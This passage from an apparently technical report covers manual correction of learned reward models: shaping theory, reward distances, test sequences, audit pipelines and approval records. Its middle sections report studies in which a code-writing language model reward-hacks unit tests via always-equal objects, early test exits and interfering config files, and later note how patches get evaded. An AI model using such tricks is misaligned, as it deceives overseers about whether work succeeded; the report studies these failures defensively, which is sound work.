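$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)+\sum_j b_j\,g_j(x,y),$$

where $g_j$ is the grade on criterion $j$ and $b_j$ is the number of points it is worth. The engineer can edit the wording, the points or the choice of grader, and deleting a criterion restores the previous reward exactly.

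She still has to scale the points to the learned score. In the medical example, a long answer with the wrong dose scored 5.9 and a short one with the right dose scored 4.0. If the criterion "gives the right dose" is worth 1 point, the short answer rises to 5.0 and still ranks lower. The criterion has to be worth more than 1.9 points to change the order. At 3 points, the short correct answer scores 7.0 and ranks above the long wrong one, but a long correct answer scores 9.0. The policy can still gain 2 points by padding, because the rule doesn't remove the learned reward for length.

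The reward depends on what the grader actually checks, even when the criterion is clearly worded. If a language model grades the dose and accepts any number stated confidently with a citation, a wrong dose presented that way also receives the 3 points, and raising the points increases the reward for the error. A program that looks up the permitted range is a safer grader for doses, while a criterion such as "explains the risks clearly" needs people to spot-check the highest-scoring answers.

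## Testing what a policy learns from the corrected reward

A corrected reward model can score every test case correctly and still train a bad policy. A test case is usually a single state or answer, but many small rewards can add up to a large total over time.

Suppose a robot has reached a checkpoint. It can finish its task for a reward of 5, or step away for nothing and come back. The designers see no value in coming back, but the learned model pays $v$ for each return. With a discount factor of 0.9, looping forever is worth

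$$0.9v+0.9^3v+0.9^5v+\dots=\frac{0.9v}{1-0.81}=\frac{0.9v}{0.19}.$$

At $v=1.0$ this comes to 4.74, so the robot does better to finish. At $v=1.1$ it comes to 5.21, and the best policy never finishes. An engineer who found a value of 1.5 and lowered it to 1.1 would have removed more than a quarter of the error without changing the robot's best behaviour. Lowering it by another 0.1, to 1.0, would have made finishing the better choice.

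The tipping point also depends on the training settings. With a discount factor of 0.99, looping is worth nearly 50 times $v$, so any $v$ above about 0.10 makes the robot loop. A correction that works in one training run can therefore fail in another with the same reward model.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in a 1998 experiment, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on reward shaping. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Similarly, slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer that gets a small reward each time it gets the ball, and these rewards can add up to more than the reward for scoring. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) offers a theory of how a change to the reward can abruptly move the policy to a different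 strategy.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Potential shaping can't cause such a switch. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi(s)$ is called the potential of $s$. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that a policy is optimal with the added term if and only if it was optimal without it. The term must have this form for every move, and $\gamma$ must be the discount factor used in training. If episodes end, the final state needs a potential of zero.

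The looping example shows this if we start from $v=0$ and give the checkpoint a potential of 2 and every other state a potential of 0.

| Move | Reward before | Added term | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 5 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |
| Step away | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −2 |
| Return | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 1.8 |

Finishing is now worth 3. One loop is worth $-2+0.9\times1.8=-0.38$, so looping forever is worth $-0.38/0.19=-2$. The gap is still 5. The robot now gets 1.8 for each return, more than the 1.1 that made it loop earlier, but it loses 2 every time it leaves.

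MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) proves that shaping lowers the value of every policy by the potential of its starting state. Here that is 2 points for every policy, so the other policies also keep their ranking.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, any change other than shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number can alter the best policy. A correction meant to change the best behaviour therefore has to break the shaping condition. An engineer can check this by adding up the discounted correction along two courses of action from the same state. If she removes the 1.1 for each return, the correction totals -5.21 for looping and zero for finishing. If the two totals were equal, the robot would still loop. But once the correction breaks the condition, the theorem no longer guarantees that other behaviour will stay the same, so she has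 to test for side effects.

Malomgré and Simoens use both cases in their proposal for interactionless learning. Where the task reward is sound, they would use the learned reward model as a potential, to guide the policy without changing which behaviour is best in the long run. For policies that are unsafe to begin with, they would apply the model as a hard penalty. The choice matters for manual correction because, if the model serves only as a potential, a patch can make learning faster or slower but can't remove a bad behaviour that the task reward makes optimal.

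### When the potential changes during training

A learned potential rarely stays fixed, because engineers refit the model or add patches. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to this case with the term

$$F=\gamma\Phi(s',t')-\Phi(s,t),$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the agent arrived in the two states. The intermediate terms still cancel, and every course of action from a given start loses the same amount. The potential doesn't even have to settle down. The agent may explore differently in the meantime, but the best policy stays the same, so an engineer can't stop the looping by adjusting the potential halfway through training either.

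The guarantee depends on the program subtracting the potential that the state had when the robot arrived, even if it has changed since. Suppose the robot arrives at the checkpoint when its potential is 2 and earns 1.8, and the engineer then lowers the potential to 1. When the robot leaves, the program should still subtract 2. If it subtracts the current value of 1, the robot keeps a point it should have lost. A single point does little harm, but if the potential tends to fall during visits, the robot can collect the difference repeatedly.

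People's advice is often hard to express as a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a potential that changes during training from any advice, such as a bonus for moving right or down in a grid, and claimed that this never changes the best policy. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues reported an error in the proof of this claim. The potential depends on the action as well as the state, so shaping lowers the values of different actions by different amounts, and the agent has to add those amounts back before it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues had wrongly assumed that starting the potential at zero made this unnecessary.

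The earlier experiments missed the error because they used only good advice, which did speed up learning. Behboudian and colleagues derived a repair, but good advice no longer helped once it was applied. They propose instead to bias the policy towards the advice at the start and let the bias fade to zero. To avoid the gap in the earlier experiments, a tester should include corrections she knows to be wrong and check whether her safeguards work.

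### Distances between reward functions

A distance between reward functions promises a check that needs no policy training. Comparing the scores directly won't do, since shaping can change every score and leave behaviour the same. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, therefore remove shaping first. Their distance, called EPIC, replaces each reward with

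$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are randomly drawn states and actions. Any shaping cancels out of this expression. The next step is to compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen distribution of moves. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for reward functions that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites.

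The looping example fits into three states (at the checkpoint, away and finished). Counting all nine pairs of states equally, including moves the robot can't make, gives these distances from the reward the designers intended, in which $v=0$:

| Learned value of a return | EPIC distance from the intended reward | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.098 | Finish |
| 1.1 | 0.108 | Loop forever |

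The distance between the two learned reward functions is only 0.0095. Going from 1.0 to 1.1 changes what the robot does, while going from 0 to 1.0 does not, even though it moves the reward function ten times as far.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the loss from training on the wrong reward. If $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ are the best policies for reward functions $R_A$ and $R_B$, the return that $\pi_B^*$ gives up under $R_A$ is at most

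$$16K\,\|R_A\|_2\,(1-\gamma)^{-1}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B),$$

where $K$ is large if the chosen distribution rarely includes the moves that the two policies make. For the reward functions with $v=1.0$ and $v=1.1$, this allows a loss of more than 20 points, though the robot has only about 5 to lose. The actual loss is 0.26, the difference between 5 and 4.74. But that is the loss according to the reward function with $v=1.0$. According to the designers, a robot that never finishes loses all 5 points. The distance between an old reward model and a corrected one limits only the loss that one of those two models would measure, and both may be wrong.

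*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani et al., 2023) gives a family of distances with stronger guarantees than EPIC. These distances remove the effects of shaping and of moving reward among possible next states, then rescale each reward function to the same size. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, as a share of the range of possible returns, which EPIC doesn't do. On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, distance correlated with actual loss at 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance.

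Estimates from samples are much rougher. Skalse and colleagues compared reward functions for a simulated robot arm, using a STARC distance that runs from 0 to 2. They estimated a distance of 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, whose true distance is 0, compared with 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target and 1.38 for a random reward. The estimates ranked the three rewards correctly, but the sampling noise would hide most manual corrections.

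A local change also has little effect on the distance if all transitions count equally. An environment with 10,000 states and 10 actions has a billion combinations of state, action and next state, so changing the reward for one of them barely changes the distance, even though a policy may make that transition hundreds of times in an episode. Distances are more useful for showing that a correction has spread too far. A patch to one corridor should barely change the distance, so a clear increase suggests that the patch has changed rewards elsewhere. To see how much of the increase is noise, the engineer can estimate the distance between the old model and a shaped copy of it, which should be zero.

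### Closing one exploit can lead to another

After a correction removes one over-rewarded behaviour, further training may produce another. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested this on a 14-billion-parameter language model that wrote programs. Its reward was programmed rather than learned, and equalled the share of tests a program passed. A program could exploit three known weaknesses in the tests by returning an object that compares as equal to any answer, ending the test run early, or adding a configuration file that interferes with the tests. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80 per cent of these tests but less than 10 per cent of a complete set never used in training.

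By about step 180 of training, 40 per cent of the programs were hacks. The researchers then copied the model and continued training each copy on a different reward.

| Reward after step 180 | Hacks among the programs |
|---|---|
| Only the equality trick still works | 61% used it after 60 steps |
| Only the configuration file still works | 54% used it after 60 steps |
| Only the early exit still works | 49% used it after 60 steps |
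| The complete tests | 6% within 20 steps, later 3% |
| Random numbers | 4 to 7% |

In the first three copies, the open exploit accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of all hacks. The two closed exploits nearly disappeared, so an engineer who counted only those would have missed the rise in overall hacking from 40 per cent to at least 49. Training on the original reward ended with about 65 per cent hacks, so closing two of the three exploits achieved rather little.

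Switching to the complete tests stopped the hacking. But when the researchers switched one copy of the model back to the original reward after 80 steps, hacks reached 25 per cent within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. They had also been showing the model a fixed set of hacks and asking whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Training on the complete tests apparently didn't change what the model could work out about the tests, since the share of hacks on which it did well on all three questions stayed at about 73 per cent.

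This is good evidence that a policy will fall back on an exploit that still earns reward. It is weaker evidence that a policy will discover a new one, because the researchers had planted all three weaknesses and the copies came from a model that was already reward hacking. A learned reward model could also behave differently, since its scores usually change gradually, whereas a test either passes or fails.

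*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) comes closer to the question of discovery. It simulates how societies close loopholes in their rules, in settings such as drug patents and credit cards. In five of these environments, training and patching alternated for 100 rounds instead of 10. The best scores came early in most environments, but the number of loopholes found kept growing to the end. Many patches addressed the wording of a rule but not the mechanism behind the exploit, and later outputs often used the same mechanism in language that seemed to comply with the patch.

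The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that ad hoc patches to behaviour are not enough. It recommends more detailed and verifiable rewards, limits on how far training can move the policy, and an evaluator that engineers update along with the policy. Manual correction can be part of updating the evaluator, but only if someone searches for new exploits after each correction.

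### A sequence of tests

Malomgré and Simoens would require every fix to pass regression tests and a search for new flaws near the fix. Both checks examine the reward model, and the looping example shows why the policy needs tests as well. Running the tests on scores first makes sense because they take little compute, and many bad corrections will fail them before anyone trains a policy.

The engineer begins with the protected set, the examples whose reward the correction must not change beyond a stated tolerance. She should choose that tolerance by considering how small changes in reward add up over a policy's total discounted reward. If no reward anywhere changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no policy's total changes by more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Two policies can then swap ranks only if their totals were within $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of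 each other. A tolerance of 0.1 can therefore reverse a lead of up to 2 points when the discount factor is 0.9, and up to 20 points when it is 0.99. Because of this, the set should contain whole courses of action, such as passing the checkpoint once and finishing, along with bad alternatives that must score lower. The correction fails if a protected score changes by more than its tolerance or if a bad alternative scores higher than a good one.

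Next, she tests similar cases that weren't used to make the correction. For the robot, these might be other checkpoints or slower returns, and for a medical chatbot, wrong doses of other drugs. She also needs similar cases where the behaviour is good, such as a robot that returns to the checkpoint because it dropped something there. If the bad cases keep their high scores, the correction is too narrow, and she has probably fixed one example rather than the underlying cause. If the good cases lose reward, the correction is too broad.

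The correction also has to work alongside the earlier ones. Suppose one engineer adds 0.6 for each return to the checkpoint because the robot recharges there, and another adds 0.6 because it reports its position there. With either bonus alone, looping is worth 2.84 and the robot still finishes, so each bonus would pass every test on its own. With both, looping is worth 5.68 and the robot never finishes. Twenty corrections make 190 pairs, so the engineer can start with pairs that affect the same states. Edits to a reward head need more care, because when their directions overlap, the result can depend on the order in which they are applied. She should apply all the corrections in the order planned for release and rerun the test cases for each earlier one. The test fails if an old fault returns, or if a new fault appears that goes away when she switches off either correction.

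She first tests behaviour with a short training run, comparing the reward with a measure that the reward model doesn't influence, such as completed tasks or blind human ratings. If the reward rises while that measure stays flat or falls, this is a classic sign of reward hacking. One policy in *The Alignment Auditor*, for example, learned to write broken fragments. If the robot stops breaking rules because it barely moves, as happened with the hard check in the sparse version of Ant, the correction has gone too far.

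It is hard to know in advance how short the run can be. In Beigi and colleagues' main experiment, performance on the complete tests peaked near step 100 and sustained hacking began at around step 164, so a 100-step run would have looked like a success. Starting a second run from a policy that exploited the old reward should reveal a remaining exploit sooner. Questions about known exploits can also give some warning. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5 per cent of programs were hacks, the rate 20 steps later was 37 per cent for those with high scores on the researchers' questions and 5 per cent for those with low scores.

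A policy can perform well even when its learned reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The policy goes to A under either ranking. If A later becomes unreachable, a policy following the learned reward goes to C, the worst of the three. The engineer can look for this error by blocking the robot's usual route in some training runs.

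After the training run, someone should search for reward hacking again, starting with the behaviours that account for most of the new policy's reward. Repeating the search that found the original fault would mostly cover cases the correction has already addressed. The hacks should be sorted by mechanism, and every kind should be counted, not just the kind the correction was meant to stop. The correction has failed if the total hasn't fallen, even if the old exploit is gone. It has also failed if the old mechanism reappears in new wording.

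The last test, which needs the most resources, compares policies trained on the corrected and uncorrected models, with the same settings and several random seeds for each. Neither reward can be used to judge the result, because each favours the policy trained on it. Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty use a definition of reward hacking from Skalse and others, in which two reward functions are hackable if switching from one policy to another raises the total under one of them and lowers it under the other. With $v=1.1$, switching from finishing to looping raises the learned total from 5 to 5.21 and lowers the intended one from 5 to 0. The engineer can make the same check on her trained policies, using the independent measure in place of the intended reward. If she finds no such pair, the result applies only to the policies she compared.

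Five seeds are often too few. In the patching experiments on Ant, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 842 points would have taken about 18 runs with each reward model. Detecting rare failures takes even more runs. If a correction leads to hacking in one training run out of ten, five runs will miss it 59 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once takes 29 runs. Most teams can't afford that many runs with large language models, so they have to rely more on the earlier tests and on monitoring after release.

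The correction fails this comparison if the independent outcome is no better than before, if training goes badly wrong on even one seed, or if a loss on some task is hidden in the average, as happened with HARVE for mathematics and code. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that reports of reward hacking give the number of independent runs, the rule for what counts as an exploit, and whether the policy could inspect the tests or scoring code. Reports should also state whether the behaviour continues after the loophole is closed. For a manual correction, the evidence for this should come from the trained policies, not the corrected scores.

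## Approving, recording and reversing corrections

A correction can pass all its tests and still be wrong, because the tests compare the reward model with someone's idea of good behaviour, which may itself be mistaken. The amount of checking and paperwork a correction needs depends partly on how often people choose the right numbers when they correct a reward model.

### How well experts set rewards

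The closest evidence comes from people who write rewards from scratch. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people an hour each to train an agent in a small grid world. All of them had used reinforcement learning in research or taken a course that covered it in depth, though 29 were still students.

The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The aim was to keep it fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

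Participants could have used a simple reward function that gave 1 point for every step on which the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97 per cent of the participants added extra rewards or penalties, and 53 per cent submitted a reward function whose best policy failed the task in at least one arrangement of food and water. Of the submissions, 83 per cent worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 per cent worked when they were in opposite corners.

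One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. By a rough calculation, if the food is nine steps away, a trip there and back earns about nothing on average, because the agent often gets thirsty and then loses a point at every step on the way back. Staying at the water earns about 0.2 points a step. If the food is only three steps away, the trip earns about 0.4 points a step, so the same rewards make the trip worthwhile.

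Most participants (83 per cent) set rewards by comparing how good the states were, as this one did. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. An engineer who corrects one score at a time can easily make the same mistake.

Participants also kept changing rewards that already worked. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 people who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier arrangement. Fifteen had earlier tried a reward function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The comparison left out the participants' own algorithms and settings, so some of the final choices may have worked well with those.

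That would still be a problem for anyone who reuses a reward. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well an agent did while learning from them. The rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. The scores cover all of training, so they also penalise rewards that an agent learns from slowly. Even so, approval of a correction should apply only to the training settings someone has tested.

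### How well people adjust forecasts

Companies have overruled models by hand for decades, and the results are easier to score than corrections to reward models. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies where planners adjusted a computer's demand forecasts. In three of the four, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

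Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, give more detail on what appear to be the same data. Planners at a food manufacturer changed 91 per cent of the forecasts. Excluding the fourth company, a retailer, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points, but more than a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction. Without any upward changes, the reduction would have been over 20 points. They blame optimism, and think large changes did better than small ones because a planner needs a good reason to risk a large change.

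At the retailer, upward changes seemed to double the error, from 32 to 65 per cent. But the planners were often estimating the stock needed to avoid running out rather than the most likely demand, and they had never defined what their number meant. An engineer who types 0 to mean "neutral" into a reward model whose neutral score is 3 makes a similar mistake.

Later results are no more favourable to human adjustment. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, ran a retail field experiment and found that people added most to long-range machine-learning forecasts with low uncertainty, and least to short-range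 ones with high uncertainty. Human judgement may therefore not help most where a model is unsure, although the experiment concerned uncertain demand rather than an uncertain reward function.

None of these percentages apply to reward models. A planner eventually learns how much the company sold, but nobody ever observes the true reward of an answer, so an engineer gets less feedback on her judgement. A bad forecast also doesn't increase demand for the product, whereas training pushes a policy toward behaviour whose reward is too high. The finding that small changes do relatively little harm doesn't hold either, because in the checkpoint example a difference of 0.1 determined whether the robot ever finished its task.

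The planners' overconfidence probably carries over to engineers correcting reward models. The planners usually felt they had good reasons for a change, but Fildes and Goodwin note that people readily explain sales movements that are really random. In their survey, 69 per cent of companies claimed to record the reason for each adjustment, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. An engineer should therefore write down her reason and the effect she expects before she runs any tests, so that she can't fit the explanation to the result.

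### From a suspected flaw to a release

Malomgré and Simoens designed the Alignment Flywheel as a chain of recorded steps between noticing a fault and releasing a fix. In their design, a scoring model rates each action that an AI system proposes, and a separate program then allows the action, blocks it, asks for a revision or escalates it to a review queue. A learned reward model can do the scoring. People, programs or both together can carry out each step:

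1. A searcher finds a case that the model rates as safe but that looks wrong. She stores the case with its score, the uncertainty and the model's version number.
2. A verifier checks the case against written rules and records the verdict. Rejected suspicions stay on file too, so nobody investigates them twice.
3. A third person or program groups similar confirmed flaws and ranks the groups by severity, novelty and how often the situation comes up in use.
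4. An engineer prepares corrections for a group, runs the regression tests and puts everything into a batch. The batch lists the old and new version numbers, the flaws behind it and the test results.
5. Someone with authority signs the batch. A digital signature lets others check that the holder of a particular secret key approved exactly this content.
6. A release manager sends the batch to a small share of the deployed systems, then to more, then to all. If the measurements get worse, she records a rollback and returns the systems to the earlier version.

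Systems accept a batch only if the signature is valid, the test evidence is present and the batch starts from a permitted version. The last condition prevents engineers from releasing corrections they have not tested together, an error that is easy to overlook. If two engineers each prepare a batch for version 4 and the first batch is released as version 5, the second engineer has to rerun her tests on version 5.

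All records go into a store where entries can be added but not changed, and each entry links to the entries it came from. This lets an auditor trace a blocked action back to the correction, the tests and the original case.

The working code does less than the design requires. In the sample batch that Malomgré and Simoens print, the signature field contains only the text "regression-verified", which anyone could type. The rollout field is empty. The test evidence consists of three counts (60 patches placed, 3 rejected, 142 flaws predicted to be covered), with no links to the flaws themselves. A reader could reconstruct what changed, but not who decided on it or why.

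### Uncertainty and audit coverage

The design separates two kinds of uncertainty. Prediction uncertainty comes from the scoring model, for example from disagreement within an ensemble. Audit coverage uncertainty comes from the people and programs that audit the model, and is high for types of cases they have hardly checked. If either is too high, the basic policy takes no action and requests a review.

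Keeping them apart is useful because a biased reward model can assign low uncertainty to answers that nobody has checked. For the same reason, the search in the first step favours cases that the model rates as safe with low uncertainty.

A patient-portal demonstration uses both measures. A hospital's assistant drafts replies to patients' messages and proposes who should see each reply first: nobody, a nurse, a clinician or an emergency team. The score falls with medication content, signs of urgency, weak evidence and insufficient review. The researchers wrote 15 fixed test cases: six that were routine, three that gave unsafe medication advice, three that interpreted lab results unsafely, and three that were borderline but already on their way to a clinician. They ran all 15 through the system, released a batch of corrections, and repeated both steps once.

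| | Allowed | Blocked | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any corrections | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| After the first batch | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| After the second batch | 9 | 6 | 0 |

At the end, the system allowed the routine and borderline replies and blocked the unsafe ones. Malomgré and Simoens say that this tests the procedure and not its medical quality. The details show that escalations can easily disappear with little checking.

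The system treats each type of case as either audited or unaudited. A type's audit coverage uncertainty is 0.85 before an audit and 0.15 after, and the threshold is 0.6. Suppose a reply with insufficient evidence has a score of 0.7 and low prediction uncertainty. The system escalates the reply while its type is unaudited, but sends it once someone marks the type as audited, even if nothing else has changed. In one step-by-step example, the program marked a whole type as audited after verifying a single synthetic case. That case had broken a rule, so it gave little evidence that replies of this type are safe.

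Random checks give a sounder measure of the error rate, but it takes 59 checks without an error to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent. At the same confidence level, a single correct case only rules out error rates above 95 per cent.

The corrections vary in quality. In the traced example, a draft reply suggested that a patient could stop taking warfarin, a blood thinner, although the evidence was conflicting. One correction added "stop taking" to a list of phrases that the system always blocks. This would also block good advice, such as "Do not stop taking your warfarin without speaking to us". The six routine test cases would probably not reveal this problem, because they concern matters such as refills, appointments and diet. Another correction in the same batch required a clinician to review any medication reply with weak evidence. This correction is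 better because it doesn't depend on the wording and still lets a correct reply through once a clinician has seen it.

### Who may approve a correction

Malomgré and Simoens match the amount of human involvement to the risk. At low risk, programs verify and correct, and people look at exceptions. At medium risk, people approve whole batches. At high risk, people also review individual cases and sign every batch before release.

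The risk of correcting a reward model depends on the correction's subject and how many inputs it affects. An exception for one state of a warehouse robot needs less scrutiny than a change to a chatbot's reward head, which can alter the score of every answer. As a reasonable minimum, the person who proposes a correction shouldn't be able to approve it or change the tests it has to pass.

A second approver helps only when she reaches her own judgement. Suppose each reviewer misses a bad correction 20 per cent of the time. Both will miss it 4 per cent of the time if they judge independently, but 12 per cent of the time if the second simply accepts the first's verdict in half of the cases. The second approver should therefore see the behaviour and give her own view before she learns the number the engineer proposed.

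The person approving a correction should choose between the original score and the corrected one. This makes it easier for her to reject the correction than if she were asked only whether to approve it. *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee, 2025) studies a similar arrangement, in which a supervisor chooses between an AI system's forecast and a planner's revision.

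Long approval meetings are another risk. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that forecast reviewers tend to adjust the items they see early in a meeting and accept the later ones unchanged. This is only an anecdote, but keeping batches small and changing the order for each reviewer takes little effort.

Sometimes there is no time for a second opinion, for example if a policy in training has started to exploit a fault in the reward model. One person should then be able to pause the training run. If she has to change the reward instead, the change should expire after a day or two unless someone else approves it.

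### What to record

The patch records described earlier give a correction's location, width, strength and source, but an approver, or an engineer who inherits the reward model a year later, needs more. The filled-in record below is for an invented correction to the checkpoint robot, which learned to collect a reward for returning instead of finishing its task.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and date | C-147, 14 September 2026 |
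| Versions | Reward model 31 before, 32 after |
| Change | Reward for returning to the checkpoint goes from 1.5 to 0, unless the robot dropped something there |
| Type and place | Override, as an exception applied to the model's output |
| Scale | Finishing is worth 5, standing still is worth 0 |
| Reason | Looping earns more than finishing, and a return has no value in itself |
| Evidence | 12 recordings of loops, and the site manager's note that returns serve no purpose |
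| Posterior before the change | Mean 1.5, standard deviation 0.2, from 60 samples |
| Effect expected before testing | The value of looping falls from 7.1 to 0, and the robot finishes |
| People | Proposed by A, verified by B, approved by C |
| Interests | A's team is behind on its delivery target, which this change would help it meet |
| Tests | 400 protected courses of action, none changed by more than 0.01, and 5 training runs with each reward model |
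| Audit coverage | Random checks cover 70 per cent of what the current policy does near checkpoints |
| Training settings | Algorithm, discount factor of 0.9, random seeds, software version, processor type |
| Policies and data affected | Policies 58 and 59, and 3,000 comparisons of policy 59's behaviour |
| Review | 14 December 2026, or earlier if anyone retrains the reward model |
| Reversal | Remove the exception, rerun the tests, and go back to policy 57 if necessary |

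The posterior shows later readers how much evidence the override contradicted. Here, 0 lies 7.5 standard deviations below the posterior mean, so the reason for the override has to come from outside the training data. The discount factor belongs in the record because it affects whether looping is worthwhile, as the earlier calculations showed.

The processor type is worth recording because it can change a run's result. When Malomgré and Simoens repeated 832 of their corridor runs unchanged, 443 gave different results. To find the cause, they ran one of them twice on each of two types of server processor. Both attempts on the first type gave 1.604167 collisions, and both on the second gave 2.000000. The processors round numbers slightly differently, and the differences grow because several robots learn in the same corridors and affect each other.

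If an engineer had trained on the old reward with the second processor type and on the corrected reward with the first, she could have credited her correction with a 20 per cent drop in collisions that the hardware alone caused. The researchers confirmed hardware as the cause for only one of the 443 runs. Averages over eight seeds differed by only about 4 per cent between the two rounds, so an engineer can avoid most of the problem by comparing averages from the same type of processor.

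A correction can be completely recorded and still be wrong. If the site manager is mistaken and the robot does something useful at the checkpoint, the correction will do harm even if every entry above is accurate. But the record makes the mistake easier to find, because it includes the claim the correction depends on and who made that claim.

### Reversing a correction

The effect of a rollback depends on how the reward model is used. In the Alignment Flywheel, the model's scores determine whether an action goes ahead, so a return to the earlier version applies from the next decision. If the scores are used for training, a rollback doesn't undo what the policy has already learned from them. In the example, deleting the exception restores the old reward exactly but doesn't change policies 58 and 59.

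Further training on the restored reward may not bring the old behaviour back. A policy learns about the reward for a behaviour only when it produces that behaviour. Suppose a correction wrongly penalised a useful type of answer, and the policy now produces it once in 10,000 answers. If the engineer removes the correction and trains on 1,000 prompts with eight answers each, there is only a 55 per cent chance that any of the 8,000 answers will be of that type. Going back to a policy saved before the correction is more reliable, but it discards everything the policy has learned since.

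The effects of a bad correction can also remain in data, so the record lists datasets as well as policies. People may have compared answers written by the affected policy, and those comparisons will include few examples of the answers the policy had stopped giving. A new reward model trained on them will have the same gap in its training data.

Removing an old correction can cause a new fault. Suppose the learned reward for returning to the checkpoint is 0.9, and a first correction lowers it to 0.6. Another engineer then adds 0.4 because the robot recharges there, which brings the reward to 1.0. Looping is now worth 4.74, less than the reward of 5 for finishing, so the robot finishes. If someone removes the first correction, the reward rises to 1.3, looping is worth 6.16, and the robot never finishes. The second engineer's tests relied on the first correction, so a rollback needs the same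 tests as any other change.

It is safer to treat a correction's expiry date as a deadline for review and to leave the correction in place until someone decides whether to keep it. If the correction switched off automatically, the old fault could return when nobody is watching. The exception is an emergency change with only one approval, which should lapse on its expiry date, and the training run should stay paused when it does.

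The review should happen sooner if the autoencoder is retrained, if a new policy may reach situations that the tests didn't cover, or if an operator withdraws the rule behind a fixed value. A patch sits at a point in the latent space of a particular autoencoder, and after retraining the same coordinates may belong to quite different states.

### Malicious and self-serving edits

A person who can change a reward model can change what an AI system does for everyone who uses it, and she may do so for her own benefit or her employer's. Suppose a company's chatbot recommends products, and someone adds 0.2 points to the reward for answers that mention the company's own brand. If two answers are otherwise equally good, the Bradley-Terry formula now gives the one that mentions the brand a 55% chance of being preferred, which a reviewer reading a few dozen pairs would hardly notice. But policy training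 optimizes the reward directly, so over many updates the policy can learn to mention the brand whenever doing so lowers the rest of the reward by less than 0.2 points.

Someone could also get a large change past the regression tests by dividing it into small ones. Ten corrections of 0.1 points can each stay within a tolerance of 0.1 but together move a score by a full point, enough to turn an even choice into a 73 per cent preference. The planner in the three-dimensional demonstration had this weakness, because it limited the loss of reward only within each round. The tests should therefore compare each new version with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous version.

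Self-serving edits are harder to recognise when the editor believes in them. In the invented record, A's team benefits if the robot spends less time at checkpoints. That doesn't make the correction wrong, but C should know about the benefit, and someone outside the team should judge whether the returns serve no purpose.

Signatures and permanent records help mainly after an edit has been made. A signature shows whose key approved the edit, but not whether the key's owner used it herself or was right to approve. A person who controls the whole store of records could rewrite its history, so a second organisation or department should keep a copy. The protected set and the test code need the same protection as the reward model, because someone could quietly remove the test cases that would expose her edit.
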